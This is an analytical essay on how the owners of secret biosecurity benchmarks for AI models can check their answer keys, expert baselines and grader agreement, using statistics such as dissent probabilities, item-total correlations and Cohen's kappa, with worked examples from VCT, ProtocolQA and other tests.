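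### How much a dissent tells

Suppose 10% of a test's answer keys are wrong, and a validator matches a wrong key only 2% of the time. The 2% figure suits multi-select items, but chance matches are much more common on ordinary multiple-choice items. How likely a mismatch is to indicate a wrong key then depends on how often validators match the correct keys.

Suppose the owner of 1,000 items assumes that 100 of them have wrong keys. Validators who match 80% of the 900 correct keys will disagree with 180 correct keys and 98 wrong ones, so a disagreement means a 35% chance that the key is wrong. Validators who match only 22%, about the average score of virologists on VCT, will disagree with 702 correct keys and the same 98 wrong ones. The chance is then 12%, barely above the 10% the owner assumed at the start.

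With *e* for the proportion of wrong keys, and *c* and *w* for the rates at which validators match correct and wrong keys, the chance of a wrong key after *n* independent dissents is

e(1 − w)ⁿ / [e(1 − w)ⁿ + (1 − e)(1 − c)ⁿ].

| Blind answers | Chance of a wrong key if validators match 80% of correct keys | Chance if they match 22% |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% |
| One matches the key | 0.3% | 1% |
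| One dissents | 35% | 12% |
| Two dissent | 73% | 15% |

A second dissent makes a wrong key much more likely in the 80% column but barely changes the probability in the 22% column. On such hard items, it would take ten independent dissents to make a wrong key more likely than a correct one. Few specialties could supply ten validators, and people who trained in the same laboratories would not be independent.

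On hard questions, a validator's answer that matches the key is far more informative than one that doesn't, because a single match cuts the chance that the key is wrong from 10% to 1%. But matches are rare, so if the test's owner kept only the questions that two validators both matched, about 5% of the good questions would survive (0.22 × 0.22). GPQA's rule therefore works only for questions that most specialists can answer.

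### Reading the dissents

So the owner of a hard test has to read what the dissenting validators wrote and check, for example, whether they gave the same alternative answer. Suppose that validators find the true answer 22% of the time, whether or not the key is right. If the key is wrong, two validators will both find the true answer about 5% of the time. Two validators who dissent from a correct key can agree with each other only by making the same mistake.

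When two validators both disagree with the answer key, there is a 15% chance that the key is wrong. If two mistaken validators give the same answer 1% of the time, that chance rises to about 50% when the two agree on an alternative. But if the question contains a tempting trap, so that two mistaken validators give the same answer 10% of the time, the chance is just 16%. Agreement is therefore strong evidence of a wrong key only when validators rarely make the same mistake.

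Written reasons help to tell these cases apart. Two validators might both wrongly answer 8.0 to the Tris question because they assumed that refrigeration doesn't change pH. If two others answer 8.6 when the answer key is 7.4, and one of them cites the manufacturer's temperature table, an adjudicator can check the table in a minute, and the number of dissenters then hardly matters.

Confidence ratings can also help identify the reliable answers of a validator whose average is low. A virologist who matches 22% of the keys overall may know a few of the items thoroughly because they have done those procedures for years. If the answers that validators mark as certain match correct keys 80% of the time, a confident dissent belongs in the 80% column of the table. The owner would need to check that rate on items whose keys are beyond dispute, since some people mark every answer as certain.

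### Showing secret items to outsiders

All this requires outsiders to read questions that the owner wants to keep secret. Test builders publish little about how they arrange this, but ordinary precautions for confidential documents would meet most of the need. The validator could leave their phone outside and work under supervision in the owner's office or another secure room, using an offline computer provided by the owner. The computer should hold standard reference works, because validators who can't look anything up will dispute some answers only because they misremember the facts.

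Each person should see only a few items. Having two validators check each of VCT's 322 questions would take 644 readings. If each person reads at most 20 questions, that requires 33 validators, each of whom sees at most about 6% of the test. *InsClaimBench* divided its sample similarly, with each pair of experts covering about 5% of the benchmark, though it did this to check quality rather than to protect secrets. A lower limit protects the items better but requires more people whom the owner trusts.

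A log should record who opened which item, when they submitted their blind answer and when the key appeared. This would help to trace a leak and let an inspector confirm, without reading the questions, that the answers were submitted before the key appeared. Nobody should take copies away, including handwritten notes. The validators' reasons for their answers need the same protection as the key, since a good explanation of a correct answer is at least as instructive as the answer.

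Remote work is cheaper but harder to control. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists to attempt the ABC-Bench tasks as a human comparison for the models, checked their résumés and told them not to use AI. To enforce this, they used the screenshot feature of Upwork, a freelancing site, and compared the submissions with answers from AI models. Secret items need a similar rule, because a validator who pastes one into a chatbot discloses it and is no longer an independent check. But using screenshots to enforce it would break the rule against copies, because each screenshot of a secret item is another copy, possibly on another company's servers.

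Revealing the recorded answer is the most sensitive step, because the validator then knows the recorded answer to a question the owner considers risky. An owner could limit this by revealing it only when the validator's answer differs. That would also save time, but it would miss some validators who reached the recorded answer for a bad reason. It would keep most recorded answers hidden on an easy test, but on a test where specialists match 22% of the correct ones, the owner would still have to reveal about four in five.

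## What do virologists' scores on laboratory troubleshooting tests show?

The 22% in the last section's calculations is roughly what virologists score on VCT. Ho and Berg quote the test's creators, who reported that experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. (That more or less settles whether the figure is a mean or a median, on which OpenAI's system cards disagree.)

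VCT's experts got almost four in five questions wrong in their own subject. They were presumably competent, so either the questions are extremely hard or something else lowered the scores. For anyone checking the answer keys, the reason matters more than the score, because it affects how seriously to take an expert who disagrees with a key.

### The experts' scores and the conditions behind them

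For the expert baselines used in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each expert saw a question for the first time, had 15 to 30 minutes to answer it, and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. Excluding language models is necessary because the baseline would otherwise partly measure the models. But the rule against consulting colleagues makes the test less like laboratory work, where people usually ask a colleague when an experiment fails.

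The first three rows of the table follow this rule. The other rows come from OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues reported most of them in August 2025, and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, added a second figure for two of the tests.

| Test | Expert score | Kind of figure | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | Mean | Virologists, in their own sub-areas |
| HPCT | 31.0% | Mean | Not seen the questions before |
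| MBCT | 32.5% | Mean | Not seen the questions before |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 42% | Median | 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory work |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 80th percentile, later called "consensus" | The same 19 |
| Long-form biorisk questions | About 20% | Approximate baseline | Human experts |
| Tacit-knowledge set | 63% | 80th percentile | PhDs in virology, genetics or microbiology, with at least a year of laboratory work |
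| Tacit-knowledge set | 80% | Consensus | As above |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 80th percentile | 12 scientists with PhDs |

The figures in the second column measure different things, so they don't establish that the tacit-knowledge set is the easiest. If five chemists take a ten-question multiple-choice quiz and score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, their mean and median are both 5, and their 80th percentile, with the usual interpolation, is 6.2. A consensus score is calculated by taking the most popular answer to each question. If the chemists went wrong on different questions, their consensus score could be 8, higher than any of them scored individually. A model that scored 7 would then be above the mean, the median and the 80th percentile, but below the consensus score.

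Pooling helps because independent mistakes tend to cancel. If nine people independently judge a true-or-false statement, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 73% of the time. Pooling doesn't correct mistakes that people share, so if five of the nine learned the same wrong rule, the majority will be wrong whenever that rule applies.

Whether AI models outperformed experts depended on the baseline. In December 2025, every model OpenAI tested on the tacit-knowledge set beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none beat the consensus baseline.

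OpenAI has also changed its label for the 54% score on ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues called it the 80th-percentile expert score, while the cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 call it the consensus. The earlier label seems more likely to be right, because the questions need written answers. Two scientists seldom write the same sentence, so it is hard to say what the most popular answer would be.

A percentile estimated from a small group is imprecise. TroubleshootingBench's threshold is the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, which lies between the third-highest and fourth-highest scores, so two people largely determine it. If OpenAI had recruited 12 different experts, the threshold might have been quite different. Even an interval from the sixth-highest score to the highest would contain the true 80th percentile of such scientists only about 91% of the time.

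Experts and models have not always answered the same questions. The 12 experts answered one question for each of TroubleshootingBench's 52 protocols, although the full set has three per protocol. Wallace and colleagues rightly tested models on the same 52 questions. For VCT, they could use only the 101 questions without images, because the model they were studying cannot read images. They compared the results with virologists' 22% average on the original test, which includes images. Those figures don't show whether virologists find the text-only questions easier.

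### How the newest models compare

GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on VCT, about two and a half times the virologists' mean. GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored slightly above the consensus on the tacit-knowledge set.

Models have been slower to catch up with scientists on ProtocolQA, which tests whether they can fix glaring mistakes added to published protocols. In December 2025 all the models OpenAI tested scored below even the median scientist's 42%, and in April 2026 they were still below 54%. It is a bit odd that models did worse, relative to people, on these questions than on the obscure ones about tacit knowledge. The format may be part of the reason, since the tacit-knowledge questions have four answer options and ProtocolQA's open-ended version has none.

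Refusals complicate these comparisons. GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessors on the tacit-knowledge set because it refused more questions. OpenAI calculated that GPT-5.2 would have scored 83.33%, above the consensus, if every refusal counted as a correct answer. Wallace and colleagues' openly released model scored about zero on the long-form questions because it always refused. A version that they trained not to refuse scored higher than the experts' 20%.

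OpenAI warns that its error bars may be too narrow on small tests. The error bars show how much a model's score would vary if it attempted the same questions again, but mostly leave out how much it would vary with different questions. On a 60-question set with scores near 80%, a new set of similar questions would typically change the score by about five percentage points, which is more than GPT-5.5 Pro's lead of less than two points over the consensus.

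### What all-or-nothing scoring does to a score

If a VCT item has five statements and an expert has a 74% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. Flipping a coin for each statement would give a 3% chance. An expert who judges roughly three in four statements correctly would therefore get about the average expert score on VCT.

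To get 22.1% of VCT items fully right, an expert would need to judge 69% of statements correctly if every item had four statements, the test's minimum, and 86% if every item had ten, the maximum. The next table assumes five statements per item. It includes the novices from Zhang and colleagues' study, who had much more time than the experts.

| Who | VCT items fully right | Statements right, if every item had five independent ones |
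|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 3.1% | 50% |
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% | 55% |
| Virologists | 22.1% | 74% |
| Novices with language models | 27.7% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.78% | 89% |

By this measure, Astra leads the virologists by 15 percentage points per statement instead of 34 per item. The lead is still large, because Astra's error rate is 11%, compared with 26% for the virologists.

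This calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption. The statements in an item all concern one scenario, so someone who understands the scenario will tend to get most of them right, while someone who doesn't will be guessing throughout. In an extreme case, a virologist who knows a fifth of the items perfectly and flips coins on the rest would also get about 22% of the items fully right, but would judge only 60% of the statements correctly.

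These two virologists would make very different validators, even though their scores are the same. The one who is right about 74% of statements across all items would have a useful opinion on most items but rarely a complete answer. The other is completely reliable on a fifth of the items and no help with the rest. We could distinguish them only by looking at their answers to individual statements.

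Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured partial success by counting how many statements a person would have to add to or remove from their selection to match the key. If the key is statements 1, 3 and 4 and someone chose 1, 4 and 5, the distance is two, because they would have to add 3 and remove 5. Novices with language models got closer to the key than novices without them on VCT, HPCT and MBCT, so their advantage did not come only from harsh scoring.

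### The other explanations

The virologists may have scored low because they had only half an hour per question. In a laboratory, they might spend a week working out why an experiment failed. Novices had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question and recorded their best guess every half hour. The scores of those without language models barely changed, which is some evidence that the time limit matters little. But experts know which manual to open, so an extra hour might help them more. The test's owner could check by giving a few experts that hour.

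VCT's baseline partly accounts for virologists' narrow specialties, because they answered questions in their own sub-areas, but a sub-area can still be broad. For example, two chemists may both separate mixtures by chromatography but use different instruments, and a chemist who has used only one might not be able to answer a question about a fault in the other.

Ambiguous wording can lower experts' scores more than beginners'. Most people would mark "Water boils at 100 °C" as true. A physicist who works in La Paz, at 3,600 metres, might mark it as false because she knows the boiling point depends on pressure, which the question doesn't give. She would then get no credit for the item.

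Wrong answer keys can't explain most of the shortfall. If they did, well over half of VCT's keys would be wrong, and Astra could hardly have matched 56% of them. Models do sometimes match wrong keys, but probably not on that scale. Virologists also scored 22% while novices scored 5%, and expertise in virology would not raise scores that much if the keys were mostly noise.

The results are also consistent with a smaller number of wrong answer keys. If 15% of the keys were wrong and the virologists never matched those, their score on the questions with correct keys would be 26% instead of 22%, and nobody would notice the difference from the average alone. If Astra never matched the wrong keys either, its score on those same questions would rise from 56% to 66%.

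The difficulty of the questions and the harsh scoring probably account for most of the virologists' low average score, and the other causes contribute an unknown amount. The virologists' individual answers, unlike their average, can be used to separate these causes further.

| Possible cause | What the experts' answers would look like |
|---|---|
| Hard item | The few who get it right do well elsewhere, and the wrong answers vary |
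| Specialty too broad | People who have done the procedure get it right, and equally able colleagues don't |
| Too little time | Scores rise when experts get another hour |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Most answers miss by one statement, which varies from person to person |
| Ambiguous wording | Experts split over one statement and mention different conditions |
| Wrong key | Experts agree with each other, against the key, on the same statement |

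An owner who has paid for an expert baseline already has much of this evidence, because the experts answered without seeing the key, as a blind check requires. Merely averaging their answers and filing them away would waste that evidence.

### Item statistics

Exam boards have long used experts' or students' answers to find bad questions. The two basic statistics are the share of people who answer an item correctly and that share split by group, which shows for whom the item is hard. An item that 5% of novices and 60% of specialists answer correctly is working as intended. If specialists do no better than novices, the item may be testing luck or something specialists don't know.

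The *item-total correlation* measures whether people who do well on the rest of the test also do better on this item. Let *p* be the share correct, M₁ the average score on the remaining items among people who got this one right, M₀ the same average among people who got it wrong, and *s* the standard deviation of everyone's scores on the remaining items. The correlation is

(M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p)).

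Suppose ten chemists answer an item. The four who get it right average 70% on the other items, the six who get it wrong average 55%, and the standard deviation of all ten scores is 12 points. The correlation between getting this item right and scoring well on the others is 15/12 × √0.24, or about 0.61, which is good. If the two averages were reversed, the correlation would be −0.61, meaning that chemists who did better on the other items tended to get this one wrong.

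A negative correlation is a good reason to check the answer key, but it doesn't prove that the key is wrong. If the question writer recorded a false statement as true, people who know the subject get the item wrong, and people who don't may match the key by accident. The boiling-water question could produce the same pattern with a defensible key, because the stronger candidates are the ones who think of altitude, but it would still need repair.

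This signal can disappear on a multi-select test. Hardly anyone matches a wrong key by luck when an item has ten statements, so strong and weak experts alike fail it. If nobody gets the item right, there are no averages to compare and the correlation can't be calculated. The test's owner can avoid this problem by calculating the statistics for each statement separately. If one statement has the wrong key, the best experts would tend to disagree with the key on that statement, while the results for the other nine would look normal.

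The bigger problem is the small number of experts. If virologists average 22%, three of them will all fail a sound item about 47% of the time (0.78³), so an item that nobody got right is no cause for alarm. If one of three succeeds, the share correct among all such experts could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%. That range narrows to 3% to 56% with two successes out of ten, and to 14% to 31% with 22 out of 100.

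Correlations are even less reliable. With ten people, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 or below about −0.63 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the chemists' −0.61 would not pass. And if expertise had no bearing on any of VCT's 322 items, about eight would still show a significant negative correlation by chance. A negative correlation is therefore useful mainly for deciding which items to read first.

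Having ten experts answer each of 322 items, at half an hour per answer, would take 1,610 hours, or about 40 working weeks for one person. The work also has to be spread over many people with the right specialties. Experts matched to their own sub-areas answer different items, so a virologist given easy items will look stronger than a better colleague given hard ones. One remedy is to have everyone also answer the same 20 or so items and compare their skill on those.

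Zhang and colleagues gave each of 60 VCT questions to only two people. This was enough to compare averages, as they intended, but two people's answers provide almost no information about any one question.

### When a model beats the experts

Zhang and colleagues report that in 2025 the leading model outperformed 94% of the virologists who took VCT. A year later, GPT-5.5 outperformed all of them. Under the test's conditions, GPT-5.5 therefore gives the recorded answer more often than any single virologist did, on questions that are hard to look up. A developer can no longer use VCT to argue that its model lacks this knowledge.

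Ho and Berg point out that a model that does badly on such tests probably adds little risk, but a model that does well may or may not add much. They thought that models beating the experts on VCT made the worry that models could help amateurs especially credible, because the questions are so hard and practical. They were still sceptical of drawing that conclusion from multiple-choice questions. Their scepticism seems to me only partly right for a test like VCT, because guessing rarely works on it. Still, knowing which statement is true is not enough to make an experiment work.

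Whether an amateur could use the knowledge is a separate matter, and Zhang and colleagues tested part of it. Ten people, mostly with arts or social-science backgrounds, answered questions from VCT and five other sets, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, did longer computer tasks. Across all the tests, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The study's headline figure, "4.16×", is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the accuracies themselves is about three and a half.)

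Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert baselines. They scored 27.7% on VCT against the experts' 22.2%, and 41.3% on HPCT against 31.0%, but did worse on MBCT, with 25.3% against 32.5%. These comparisons are weaker than the one between the two groups of novices. If the 27.7% is based on about 60 answers, its standard error is nearly six percentage points, about as large as the lead over the virologists. The difference between that score and the 5.1% for novices without models is much too large to be due to chance. The novices also had at least three times as long per question as the experts.

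The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On MBCT, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices who used models. A model's score can therefore overstate how well a beginner would do with its help, at least for the models of 2025. All of these tests took place on a screen, so they don't show how the same people would perform in a laboratory.

A model that outscores every individual expert would not necessarily outscore experts working together. VCT's virologists worked alone under a time limit, and a few of them would probably do much better if they had several hours and could discuss the questions. No published VCT baseline measures how well such a group would score.

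Virologists are still qualified to check the test, because judging whether one disputed statement is true, with the key, the author's reasons and the literature at hand, is easier than producing a complete answer in half an hour. Because the model does well on the test, its mismatches with the key can help them choose which items to check. If OpenAI's two figures for Astra differ only in how they treat refusals, the model gave answers that didn't match the key on about 119 of VCT's 322 items. Two virologists could each spend an hour on each of those items for a total of 238 hours, about a seventh of the time that ten answers to every item would take.

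## How closely do graders agree on written answers?

A program can mark VCT, but scores on four other tests depend partly on who marks the written answers: OpenAI's long-form biorisk questions, OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and SecureBio's World Class Biology set.

### Marking against a rubric

Suppose a chemist weighs a glass beaker straight from a drying oven, and a question asks whether the reading will be too high or too low, why, and how to avoid the error. The reading will be too low because warm air rising around the beaker lifts it slightly. A rubric might give one point each for "too low", the rising air, and letting the beaker cool first. *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of questions about pancreatic cancer, also deducts points for things a good answer shouldn't contain, then divides the total by the maximum possible score.

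Two careful graders can mark the same answer differently. If an answer gives "air currents" as the cause, one may accept it while the other requires it to mention warm air. To measure how often this happens, the test's owner has both graders mark the same answers without seeing each other's marks. The owner should also hide who or what wrote each answer, since a grader who expects one model to be better may mark its answers more generously.

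### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of answers that both graders marked the same. It can be high even if the graders never read the answers, because two graders who fail nearly everything will agree most of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

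Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. We calculate Pₑ, the rate of agreement expected by chance, by assuming that each grader passes their usual share of answers at random.

For example, two graders mark 100 answers as follows:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 5 | 5 |
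| First grader fails | 5 | 85 |

The two graders agree on 90 of the 100 answers. Each grader passes 10% of the answers, so by chance both would pass 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both would fail 81% (0.9 × 0.9), for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If both graders had instead passed 45 answers, failed 45 and disagreed on 10, with each passing five of those 10, they would still agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

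Kappa can therefore fall even when the graders are no worse at their job. Suppose each grader independently gives the right mark 95% of the time:

| Answers that deserve to pass | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 50% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 90.5% | 65% | 0.73 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 83% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 89% | 0.14 |

The low kappa values reflect a real problem with the grading, though statisticians sometimes treat them as a defect of kappa. When 5% of a model's answers deserve to pass, each grader passes 9.5%, so the model gets nearly twice the score it deserves, and half of those passes are mistakes.

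Rare failures have the same effect. *BIABench* (2026) tests AI agents on analysing biological images, and an AI grader marks their work. A cell biologist marked the same work without seeing the AI grader's decisions. On the most critical rubric items the two agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.52. The biologist failed 8 of the 221 items, and the AI grader also failed 4 of those. A grader that passed every item without reading the work would have agreed with the biologist 96% of the time.

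Two other statistics, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1, often appear beside kappa. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle partial marks, missing marks and more than two graders. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but its estimate of chance agreement falls when nearly every answer gets the same mark. For the 100 answers above, alpha is 0.45 and AC1 is 0.88. A developer could make the same marks look mediocre or excellent by choosing the statistic, so the four counts in the first table are more useful than any of the three statistics.

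Fixed cut-offs for kappa have the same problem. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common minimum and notes that many texts recommend 0.80. The graders in the second table would meet the 0.80 standard or fall short of 0.60, depending on how many answers deserved to pass.

### Two reviews of test questions

Test builders also use these statistics when experts review the questions themselves, and the results vary widely. *MTBBench* (2025) tests AI agents on the kind of cases that hospital cancer specialists discuss as a group. Its builders revised the questions in several internal audits, then sent them to ten outside experts from different countries and hospitals. To measure consistency, the experts rated a shared set of 45 questions as good, in need of minor rewording, or inappropriate. Pairs of experts gave the same rating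 94% of the time on average, and their mean kappa was 0.81.

Experts agreed much less in *WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test of the mathematics behind wireless communication. Five doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers scored candidate questions from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a vote to include the question. Across 2,456 pairs of ratings, the two reviewers agreed on whether to include a question 64.1% of the time, and kappa was 0.164.

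The reviewers voted to include 69% of the time, so neither outcome was rare enough to explain the low kappa. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement at that rate, and the reviewers agreed only seven percentage points more often than that. Many of the disagreements were narrow, with one reviewer giving a 2 and the other a 3 in 45% of them. Li and colleagues say their records don't establish high reliability.

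*MTBBench*'s experts saw questions that had already passed several audits, so most of them probably deserved the same rating, whereas Li and colleagues' reviewers were screening AI-generated candidates, of which the project eventually kept 77%. Both groups judged whether questions were good enough to use, so neither kappa measures how consistently the same people would have marked a model's written answers.

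The wireless result is still a warning for owners of secret tests. If a single specialist approves each item, the owner can't know whether a second would have agreed. In the wireless result, the second reviewer's opinion differed from the first's on more than a third of the questions.

### Validating an AI grader

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so developers usually give the job to an AI model. To validate that grader, they compare its marks with experts' marks on a sample. For *PanCanBench*, two oncology fellows independently graded answers to 40 questions set aside for this purpose, with 424 rubric criteria in all. The researchers compared the agreement between the fellows with the average agreement between each fellow and the AI grader, GPT-5. Setting questions aside matters because measuring agreement on the same answers used to adjust the grader gives a figure that is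 too high.

*BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, reports the results of a similar check on 200 marks:

| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| First reviewer and AI grader | 89.5% | 0.69 |
| Second reviewer and AI grader | 87.0% | 0.64 |

*BLUEX v2* treats the agreement between the two people as a practical ceiling for the AI grader. That level of agreement is a sensible target, but an AI grader can exceed it. For example, if two experts are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree with each other on 82% of answers, while a perfect grader would agree with each of them on 90%.

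The direction of a grader's mistakes matters as well as their number. The AI grader in *BLUEX v2* mostly erred by giving credit where the reviewers gave none. It differed from the first reviewer on 10.5% of marks, so if every difference had been generous, its scores would have been 10.5 percentage points too high. If the differences had been evenly split between generous and harsh, the average would not have changed. Uniform leniency has little effect on how models rank, but a safety test compares each model with a threshold. Harsh grading is worse there because it could hide a dangerous capability, while lenient grading could trigger safeguards that a model doesn't need.

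AI graders can be harsher than human ones. *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025) compared ChatGPT's marks with a human grader's on medical students' answers. ChatGPT gave full marks less often, and agreement was no better than chance (kappa = −0.08). Their marks were closest on checklist-style rubric items and differed most on items that were worded subjectively or required specialist knowledge. Most biosecurity rubrics presumably require specialist knowledge too.

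The sample should also include answers written by scientists, because OpenAI compares models' scores with experts' scores. A grader that gives higher marks to long, polished answers would favour models over a virologist who writes two lines. The owner should repeat the check whenever the grader changes. In an early trial by Li and colleagues, a model's score varied by 3.4 to 9.3 percentage points in the worst cases, depending on which AI did the grading.

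The people who validate the grader for a secret test have to read the questions and some very good answers, so they need the same supervised access as the validators who check the answer keys.

### What biology tests report

Few biology evaluations from 2025 and 2026 include published agreement figures for their graders, and there seem to be none for the withheld biosecurity tests. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) calls for such a figure.

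OpenAI checked the grader for its long-form biorisk questions, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The grader was a version of OpenAI's o1-preview model from before safety training, presumably because a safety-trained model might refuse to read the answers. OpenAI compared the grader's marks with those of "a trusted biosecurity expert", then adjusted the rubric and the grader in response to the expert's feedback. It doesn't report how often the grader and the expert agreed. Because it used only one expert, it also couldn't compare their agreement with the agreement between human experts.

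Wallace and colleagues say that a prompted GPT-4o graded ProtocolQA. They give no figures for grader agreement in their descriptions of that test or the other written ones.

Public biology tests don't always have better checks on grading. *Eigen-Agent* (2025) reports scores on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but the model o3-mini marked the answers, with no human adjudication. It describes a plan for two experts to mark 20 of the items without knowing which model had answered. This would help, but so few items would give only a rough estimate of agreement. If o3-mini matched an expert on 18 of the 20, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

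*BIABench* is one of the exceptions. Another is *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), which compared its human graders with each other and gave them five questions twice to check whether each grader's marks were consistent. Agreement between graders was fairly modest on some aspects of quality, and the researchers concluded that those judgements were partly subjective. An AI grader can't be expected to match expert marks consistently on aspects where experts disagree.

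### When graders agree on the wrong mark

Suppose the rubric for the beaker question mistakenly lists "too high" as the correct answer instead of "too low". Of 100 answers, 60 say "too high" and 40 say "too low". Two careful graders following the rubric will both give the point to the 60 and refuse it to the 40. They agree on every answer, so kappa is 1, but all 100 marks are wrong.

If two people grade answers using a rubric that contains a mistake, they can agree with each other and both be wrong. An AI grader that followed the same rubric would agree with them, so validating it against their grades wouldn't reveal the mistake. Agreement statistics measure only how consistently graders apply a rubric.

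Even when the rubric is sound, graders may agree because they share a marking habit. In the ventilation study, ChatGPT's marks were consistent enough across five separate sessions to meet a standard for high-stakes exams, but they were almost unrelated to the human grader's. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three AI models marked the same 15 essay answers from a Thai law exam. The mean weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large differences in marks more heavily than small ones, was 0.71 among the models and 0.47 among the examiners.

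Most of the difference in agreement between the models and the examiners came from three disputed answers to one question. Without those three, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. The models' higher agreement doesn't show that they were better graders. They may have graded the disputed answers correctly, or they may have made the same mistake. An owner who replaced the examiners with the models would get a higher agreement figure but lose the sign that something about that question needed attention.

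### Writing the rubric twice

The remedy is to have a specialist write a second rubric without seeing the author's. The specialist answers the question, then lists the points a good answer should contain. For the beaker question, the second rubric would have "too low" where the author's has "too high", and the owner could correct the mistake before anyone marked an answer.

Other differences between the rubrics are harder to spot by reading, such as a point that one author considers essential and the other optional. To find out whether these differences matter, the owner can have one grader mark the same answers with each rubric. If the scores barely change, the choice of rubric isn't important, but if they change a lot, an adjudicator should look at the points responsible.

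Asking a specialist to criticise the existing rubric is cheaper, but people tend to accept a plausible rubric, just as they do a plausible answer key. It helps to show the specialist real answers that failed and ask whether any deserved to pass. Graders should also be able to say that a rubric point makes no sense. The biologist who checked *BIABench* could skip any item that the evidence didn't settle, and skipped 13 of the 105 distinct items in at least half of the runs where they appeared. One of the 13 items was about whether the agent had respected the user's restrictions on tools, in tasks where the user hadn't set any.

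A rubric that lists several acceptable explanations is better than a checklist of required words. With a checklist, two graders would nearly always agree, but good answers in other words would fail, as with the "carry-over" rubric for the pH electrode. A second specialist is likely to think of acceptable explanations that the rubric's author missed.

Two hours per question would be enough for many rubrics. At that rate, the 70 questions that Wallace and colleagues counted in World Class Biology in 2025 would take 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks. The second writer should come from a different laboratory, because people who trained together may put the same mistake in both rubrics.

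## Can disagreement among AI models show which answers are wrong?

If a specialist needs two hours to check each question, the owner of a large test needs to know which ones to check first. The owner can have several AI models answer each question several times, then flag the questions where the models converge on an answer that differs from the answer key. Experts review the flagged questions before the rest. The models' answers determine only the order of review, and the experts decide whether the key is wrong.

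Many owners already have the data for this. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* that every test run saves the model's answer to each question, though leaderboards reduce those answers to a single score. They reused three models' answers to MMStar, a public set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), every readable answer was the same option, but the answer key listed a different one. They call these questions "candidates" and leave human reviewers to judge them. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes the same approach for a test of word meanings, in which models pick out suspicious labels and experts settle them.

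### A worked example

Suppose 30 of a test's 300 items have wrong answer keys, and the models flag 70% of the wrong keys and 8% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong key | Correct key | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 21 | about 22 | about 43 |
| Not flagged | 9 | about 248 | about 257 |

Experts who review the 43 flagged items and judge each one correctly find 21 errors, compared with about four if they had picked 43 items at random. Finding the other nine errors takes much more work, because the experts would have to read about 29 unflagged items for each one.

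In practice, the owner doesn't know how many errors remain, so experts can also review a random sample of unflagged items to estimate the number. If nine errors remain, a sample of 43 would contain one or two of them on average, but about 19% of the time it would contain none. Finding no errors in the sample is therefore only weak evidence that the unflagged items are correct.

It is best to shuffle the disputed questions together with the undisputed ones, as the BioEVAL consortium did with its hard and easy questions. A reviewer who knows that the models dispute every question may side with them too readily. For the same reason, reviewers should answer each question before seeing the key or the models' answer.

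Flagging can also bias scores upward, because it can reveal a wrong key that lost the models a mark but never one that gave them a mark they didn't deserve. In the example, correcting 21 keys could raise a model's score by up to seven percentage points. If the models had made the same mistake as the author on five of the nine missed items, they would keep those five marks. A review limited to the VCT items on which GPT-6 Astra contradicted the key would have the same bias. For a safety test, a score that is slightly too high is probably better than one that is slightly too low, but the test's owner should know about the bias.

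### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) combined expert review with model answers to check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists first judged whether each question, its answer and its worked solution were valid. Leading models then made eight attempts at each question, and a program compared their final answers with the key, allowing for differences in format and rounding. Internal experts weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted a question unchanged only if they found no fault in its wording or answer and no serious ambiguity. 668 questions passed.

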